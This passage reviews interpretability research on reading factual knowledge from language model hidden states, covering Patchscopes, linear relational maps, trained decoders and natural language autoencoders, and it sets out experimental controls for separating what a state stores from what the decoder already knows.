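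For the sport a person plays, the map was faithful from layer 7 to layer 17 of 28, then its faithfulness fell steeply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the state switches at this depth from describing the person to predicting the next token. When they removed the words "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the sport became the next token after the name, the drop disappeared. This supports the explanation that Ghandeharioun and colleagues give for the decline in patching.

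To check whether the model uses what the map reads, they ran the map backwards. For a change from trumpet to guitar, they computed

$$\Delta s=W^{\dagger}(o'-o),$$

where $o$ and $o'$ are the final states for the two instruments and $W^\dagger$ is an approximate inverse of $W$ that keeps only its strongest directions. Adding $\Delta s$ to the state at "Davis" made GPT-J continue with "guitar". Across relations, such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, at the best layer and number of directions for each relation. Edits worked best on the relations with the most faithful maps, with a correlation of 0.84.

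The map can also recover a fact that the model doesn't state. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that contained a false statement twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo," followed by the same sentence with the answer left blank. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in 2% of 11,891 such prompts, while the relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54%.

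Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the main measurement on OLMo-3-7B and found the same wide range, from 7.5% for people's fathers to 87.5% for capital cities. Across 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the map for capitals gave 12 correct answers, and it still gave 12 when they replaced its matrix term with the one from the map for largest cities. The constant alone gave none. The constant seems to specify which fact to produce, while the matrix term mostly indicates the country.

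In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps extracted broad properties that several relations share. For example, the map from a capital to its country and the map from a food to its country both extract a country. A faithful map is therefore evidence that the state contains such a property, which is a weaker claim than saying it stores each fact separately.

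Faithfulness can also be high because there are few possible answers. OLMo's answer to which university a person attended begins with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always returned this token would score 59%. A map may also fail because the model associates the name with the wrong person or thing. For the actor Barry Sobel, Rohweder and colleagues' readout ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" near the top, which fits the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it gave "machining" and "manufacturing". Confusions like these may be why both the probe and the patch scored only about 18% on constellations in GPT-J.

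Rohweder and colleagues then tried to predict which relations would have faithful maps. They averaged derivatives over prompts of the form "France is known for", used them to read each subject's state, and recorded how highly the model's answer ranked. The readout uses no information about the relation, but its scores correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across 28 relations in OLMo. In six other models, including the 2026 Qwen3.8 27B, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. They conclude that linear maps work when the answer is prominent in the subject's state. This is plausible, but in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B the ordinary vocabulary projection predicted faithfulness better than their readout.

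None of this means that the first layers hold much linearly readable knowledge. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps on more facts per relation than Hernandez and colleagues used. The starting embeddings gave some signal, but accuracy was much higher in later layers and peaked at about 75% of the depth in all three models tested on a standard set of Wikipedia facts.

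### Two-step questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to its performer, John Lennon (the bridge entity), and from him to his spouse, Yoko Ono. Models often fail at this even when they can recall each fact separately.

In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' repair experiment on Vicuna 13B, starting the prompt with "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 19.57% to 35.71%, compared with 50% for patching. The 35.71% can't be a share of all 46 questions, since 16 correct answers would be 34.78% and 17 would be 36.96%, so some questions may be missing. The model had to stop after 20 tokens, which leaves hardly any room to think step by step. The sample is also much less varied than its size suggests, because 33 of the 46 questions start from a food and ask for the capital, largest city, language or currency of its country. Ghandeharioun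 and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as a rival to step-by-step prompting.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used patching on a larger scale to find out when a model works out the bridge entity. From a set of 82,020 two-step questions, they removed those a model could answer by a shortcut, such as saying "Yoko Ono" in response to "The spouse of Imagine is". They took the state at "Imagine" from each layer and patched it into every layer of a description prompt, generating three texts each time. If any of these texts gave the bridge entity, they counted it as present at that source layer. They did the same at the last token of the question for the final answer. For questions that the models answered correctly, the results included:

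| Model (layers) | Bridge found at the end of the first step | Mean first layer, bridge | Mean first layer, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The bridge becomes readable at 14 to 34% of the model's depth, before the final answer does. Patching recovered the bridge at these early layers even though it was not among the top tokens of the direct vocabulary projection.

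Random hits can't account for much of this, because in LLaMA 2 13B each question had 4,800 chances to produce the bridge entity, and in half of the cases it never appeared. A systematic error is more worrying. A state that identifies only the song could lead the model to write "song by John Lennon" in the description prompt, even if the model had not worked out the performer in the original run. Patching the state of "Imagine" from a text that doesn't mention a performer would show how often this happens. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), which uses the same setup, warns that text generated from shallow layers is noisy and can match the expected entity spuriously. It reports results with and without a filter for such matches.

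Biran and colleagues argue that models fail when the bridge appears too late, because the remaining layers may no longer hold the second fact. The layer averages support this only modestly. In four of six models, the bridge appeared later in failed questions than in correct ones, by three layers in LLaMA 3 8B but by less than one in LLaMA 2 7B. In the remaining two models, it appeared slightly earlier in failed questions.

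They tested the idea more directly with back-patching. They ran a question the model had failed, saved a state from a later layer, and reran the question with that state inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. This gives the model a second pass through the layers in between. With the best pair of layers for each question, back-patching fixed 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. Unlike the repair on Vicuna, it works at the last token, so the experimenter doesn't need to know where the question divides.

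A 40-layer model has 780 such pairs, and any of them could produce the right answer by disturbing the computation alone. Biran and colleagues report no comparison with random disturbances of similar size. They also report that back-patching kept 100% of the correct answers, but the same rule makes this almost inevitable, since moving a state back by one layer will often change very little. They don't consider back-patching a practical method, because nobody yet knows how to choose the layers in advance.

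Looped models run the same layers several times, which builds the second pass into the architecture and lets each pass use the same stored facts. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026), which studies two-step questions in the looped Ouro models, cites experiments on models trained from scratch. In those experiments, the bridge entity became decodable over successive loops and began to affect the answer.

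## Separating the state's content from the decoder's knowledge

When a patched state makes the model complete "The capital of x is" with "Paris", the state may have contained only "France". The model learned France's capital in training, so the layers after the patch can supply "Paris". Fitted linear maps have a milder version of this problem because they can learn common word pairs, while a Patchscope can use anything the model learned in training.

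Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the layers after the patch can decode the answer from the state without further help from the source text. If a layer-5 state gives "Paris", enough information from the source text had reached that position by layer 5 to determine the answer, but the model may not have retrieved the capital by then. When one model both produces and decodes the state, the answer is still good evidence of what that model knows, though even this is doubtful with a different or retrained decoder.

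Suppose the target prompt is "The currency of x", the patched state comes from "France", and the model writes "euro". There are three possible explanations:

- The state stores the fact. Some part of it represents the euro, and would be different if the source model had learned that France uses the peso.
- The state is a pointer. It identifies France, and the decoding layers look up the currency.
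- The decoder guesses. The prompt asks for a currency, and "euro" is a common answer whatever the state contains.

Accuracy on true facts can expose guessing, but it can't separate a stored fact from a pointer. Let $C$ be the country and $Y$ its currency. If each country has one currency, $C$ determines $Y$, so any state $h$ that identifies the country satisfies

$$I(h;Y)=H(Y).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the currency, and $I(h;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the state $h$ removes for someone who knows every country's currency. The embedding of the word "France" already meets this condition before any layer has run. An experiment can tell whether the state stores the currency or the decoder looks it up from the country only if it breaks the link between the country and its usual currency.

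### A baseline without hidden states

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether decoded descriptions contain anything that the source text alone would not provide. On the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they tested a Patchscope, which received a single state, and a decoder trained with LatentQA, which received every token's state at one layer. The baseline was the same model without a patch, given the source text followed by the question.

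| Relation | Text only | LatentQA decoder | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 82% | 79% | 31% |
| Country a food comes from | 58% | 45% | 21% |
| Position an athlete plays | 59% | 66% | 41% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 76% | 84% | 73% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 67% | 32% |
| Constellation of a star | 43% | 41% | 28% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 38% |

The decoders' scores are averages over source layers 1 to 15. On Ministral-8B, the text baseline averaged 68%, the LatentQA decoder 61% and the Patchscope 27%.

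Li and colleagues conclude that these tasks don't require access to hidden states. The same is true of the earlier patching experiment on GPT-J. It used only facts that GPT-J could produce from ordinary text, so a text baseline would have scored 100%.

Li and colleagues also argue that the decoders should have beaten the baseline if they were using privileged information, meaning information available only inside the model. This argument is less convincing because the decoder started as a copy of the source model. Even a perfect reading of the facts stored in a state would mostly give the facts that the model writes when asked. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish facts read from the state from facts the decoder already knew, and the tie isn't evidence for either.

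The Patchscope scores were also unstable. The average rose from 38% to 49% when Li and colleagues ran the jobs one after another instead of in parallel, so small differences between Patchscope results mean little.

In another experiment, they trained models to reconstruct the source text from layer-15 states, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone. Reconstructions from the states of all tokens were almost word for word. Those from a single state kept the structure but often changed the names, so "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". From text reconstructed from one state, they could still answer up to 44% of the currency questions, compared with 31% for the Patchscope, but only 5 to 9% of the constellation questions, compared with 28%. With a single state from layer 7, the score on currencies was 25%.

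A decoder could therefore succeed on some of these tasks by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues question how useful this is for interpretability, because the user already has the input. For early layers, though, researchers often want to know how much of the input can be recovered from a state. For example, they can't tell from reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" that the layer-3 state at "Wales" doesn't yet represent Diana.

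### Giving the two models different facts

Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with six attributes such as a country and a favourite food, so that the decoder could not recall the facts from a name alone. They fine-tuned a source model on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people, but the decoder never saw these texts. They then took the source model's states from the prompt "My name is", followed by a person's name, and asked the decoder about the person.

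In the plain version, the attributes fit the names. Mohammad Aziz, for example, comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The LatentQA decoder named the right country for 72% of people. A second version shuffled the attributes, so that Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing, and accuracy on countries fell to 3%. With states from the shuffled model, the decoder's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. The decoder was evidently recovering the name and inferring likely attributes from it.

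The Patchscope still scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games in the shuffled version. Li and colleagues attribute this to luck, since there are few common answers and the Patchscope could output one at every target layer.

In the last version, all the names and attributes were made up, such as the country Veloria, and both decoders scored zero. They might have failed even if the state contained the fact, because a decoder that has never encountered "Veloria" would have to spell it from the state. The shuffled version avoids this problem because its answers are all familiar words.

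Li and colleagues also trained the decoder on a larger set of made-up people. When the source model had been trained on them too, the Patchscope averaged 35% over the six attributes and the LatentQA decoder 24%. When it hadn't, the averages were 37% and 27%. The decoders did just as well when the source model couldn't have stored the answers, so the answers must have come from the decoders' own weights. Some were probably correct by chance, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

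### Random labels as a control

The shuffled attributes resemble an older test for probes, as Li and colleagues note. A probe trained on hidden states may predict parts of speech well because the states represent grammar, or because it has memorised which tag goes with which word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) separates these explanations by training a second probe on random tags. Each word in the vocabulary gets a fixed tag, so "dog" might always count as a verb. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

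On states from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 97.3% is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's 97.2% that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the network's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed its accuracy on real parts of speech.

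Control tasks also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe memorise. The same effect could inflate probe scores on the early layers of a transformer.

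*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses a prompted language model as the probe, reports a score of 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below the score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels.

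*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the most recent study to use control tasks, trains probes to predict whether patching a state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test this, the study also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, so they must use something besides position. The average difference in AUROC was 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

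An untrained Patchscope has no training labels to randomise, but its decoder can draw on facts memorised during the model's own training, such as which currency France uses. The random assignment therefore has to go into the source model, as in Li and colleagues' shuffled version. A high score on these shuffled facts counts in favour of the patched readout, because the decoder can get them right only by using the patched state. For a probe, a high score on random labels is instead a bad sign, because it shows that the probe can memorise.

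### A reply from trained decoders

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their activation oracles, using 100 invented people and 500 texts about each. They trained the oracles only on states from the original models, then applied them to copies fine-tuned on the invented facts. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%.

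Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given attribute value, so a decoder that always gave the same answer would score about 3 to 5%. The trained oracles scored higher than this, while the untrained models did not. Since the trained oracles couldn't have got the facts from their own weights, this is good evidence that the states contained some facts about the person as well as the person's name.

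In another test of this kind, Karvonen and colleagues applied the oracles to versions of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the prompts, but the oracle named it in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

The oracles still couldn't read most of the invented facts. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, so they had learned far more than the oracles could read. One explanation is that a model given only "My name is Maria Silva" identifies her but doesn't retrieve her favourite food until asked, in which case its states would mostly encode who she is rather than the facts about her. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned knowledge was also brittle, since the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions. They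 add that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low.

### Decoders that invent details

A decoder's knowledge can also produce wrong answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One describes a state in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description. The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label what the state contains.

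These descriptions can include false claims about the source text. For example, if the text mentions a dynasty, the description may wrongly say that the text names a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. One would expect such errors if the state encodes the dynasty and the decoder adds a king from its own knowledge. With a different question, the decoder could add a correct answer in the same way, even if the state didn't contain it.

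They also tested whether the descriptions relate to the model's behavior. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, a description of its state gave "rabbit" as the line's last word. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. The reconstructed directions can therefore influence the output, but steering towards "mouse" might work even if the original state had contained no plan to write "rabbit".

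*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims in such descriptions against the source text. For four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims. These claims are not necessarily all false, because a state may contain a plan that isn't in the text, but many were plainly wrong. For example, one text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

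When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the reconstructions improved. A wrong name can help the reconstructor if it suggests the right kind of text, so training can reward made-up details. They also cite Zhang and Turner (2026), who found that these autoencoders can reach similar reconstruction accuracy even when their descriptions differ in plausibility. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is true.

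The descriptions do carry specific information, though. Lek and colleagues had another language model answer questions about a text from its description alone, then swapped in the description of a nearly identical text. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ mainly in who lent the book. After a few hundred training steps, the correct answer was about 3 to 11 times as probable with the matching description as with the other one.

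*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) ran a similar comparison with the reconstructor as the judge. The right description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions of itself with one claim falsified, it won only 60.2% of the time, in a sample of 35. With a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. The test also assumes the original description is true. If many of its claims were already unsupported, some comparisons were between one false claim and another, and no judge could have done well on those.

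### Controls for "The currency of x"

A study can combine these tests as controls for a single question. In a hypothetical set of 100 countries, 20 use the euro and each of the others has its own currency. A decoder that always outputs "euro" scores 20% without using the state. If success at any target layer counts, a decoder that outputs a different currency at each of GPT-J's 28 layers, including the euro, would score 47%, also without using the state.

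The simplest control is to run the target prompt without a patch. If the model still writes "euro", the prompt alone can explain that answer. But without a patch, the model may write about "x" as a variable in algebra. The control would then underestimate how often the model writes "euro" when a patch conveys only that "x" is a country.

Patching in a random vector of the same length as the real state tests whether any disturbance at "x" produces a currency. The lengths must match because, as Pepper and colleagues found, rescaling a vector can change its description completely. But a random vector is unlike anything the model normally processes, so it may produce nonsense where a vague but realistic state would lead the model to guess. The average of all 100 countries' states would be a better control, since it could represent "a country" without indicating which one.

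Another country's state is a stronger test. If Japan's state replaces France's, the answer should change to "yen". Suppose the experimenter swaps states at random among the 100 countries and still scores each answer against the original country. A decoder that always says "euro" keeps its 20%. One that reads every country correctly falls from 100% to

$$\frac{20}{100}\times\frac{19}{99}\approx 4\%,$$

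because it is now right only when a euro country happens to receive another euro country's state. The choice of swap matters. A decoder that reads only "European country" and answers "euro" could pass the test with Japan, but it would fail with Denmark, which uses the krone.

A successful swap rules out guessing, but the state could still just identify the subject, leaving the decoder to supply the facts about it. A source text that contradicts common knowledge can test for this. Suppose the text says that France has replaced the euro with the peso, then mentions France again, and the experimenter patches the state from that last mention. If the decoder writes "peso", the state must have carried that information, because the decoder's weights associate France with the euro. If it writes "euro", the result is ambiguous. The decoder may have looked up the usual currency, the state may store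 what the source model learned in training, or the false claim may not have reached the last "France" by that layer.

Even an answer of "peso" would show only that the state can carry a fact from the surrounding text. To test for a fact that the source model learned in training, the experimenter can fine-tune that model to associate France with the peso, then decode its states with the original model. An answer of "peso" then indicates that the state carried the learned fact, while "euro" indicates that the answer came from the decoder's own knowledge.

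| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | The prompt alone produces the answer | Chen and colleagues, for each word of a description |
| Random vector of equal length | Any disturbance produces the answer | Apparently none for factual questions |
| Another country's state | The decoder responds only to "a country" | Lek and colleagues and Denamganaï, with swapped descriptions |
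| Contradictory source text | The decoder supplies the answer from its weights | Hernandez and colleagues, with linear maps |
| Different facts in the source model | The decoder supplies the answer from its weights | Li and colleagues; Karvonen and colleagues |

The test by Hernandez and colleagues doesn't fully separate storage from lookup. Their map often recovered the true capital after a false statement about it, but they had built the map from the model's later layers, which may do the lookup themselves.

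Experiments that gave the source model different facts provide little evidence about early layers in particular. Li and colleagues averaged scores over source layers 1 to 15 of 32, and Karvonen and colleagues took states from halfway through each model. Running the peso test separately at each source layer would show where the answer changes from "euro" to "peso", if it changes at all.
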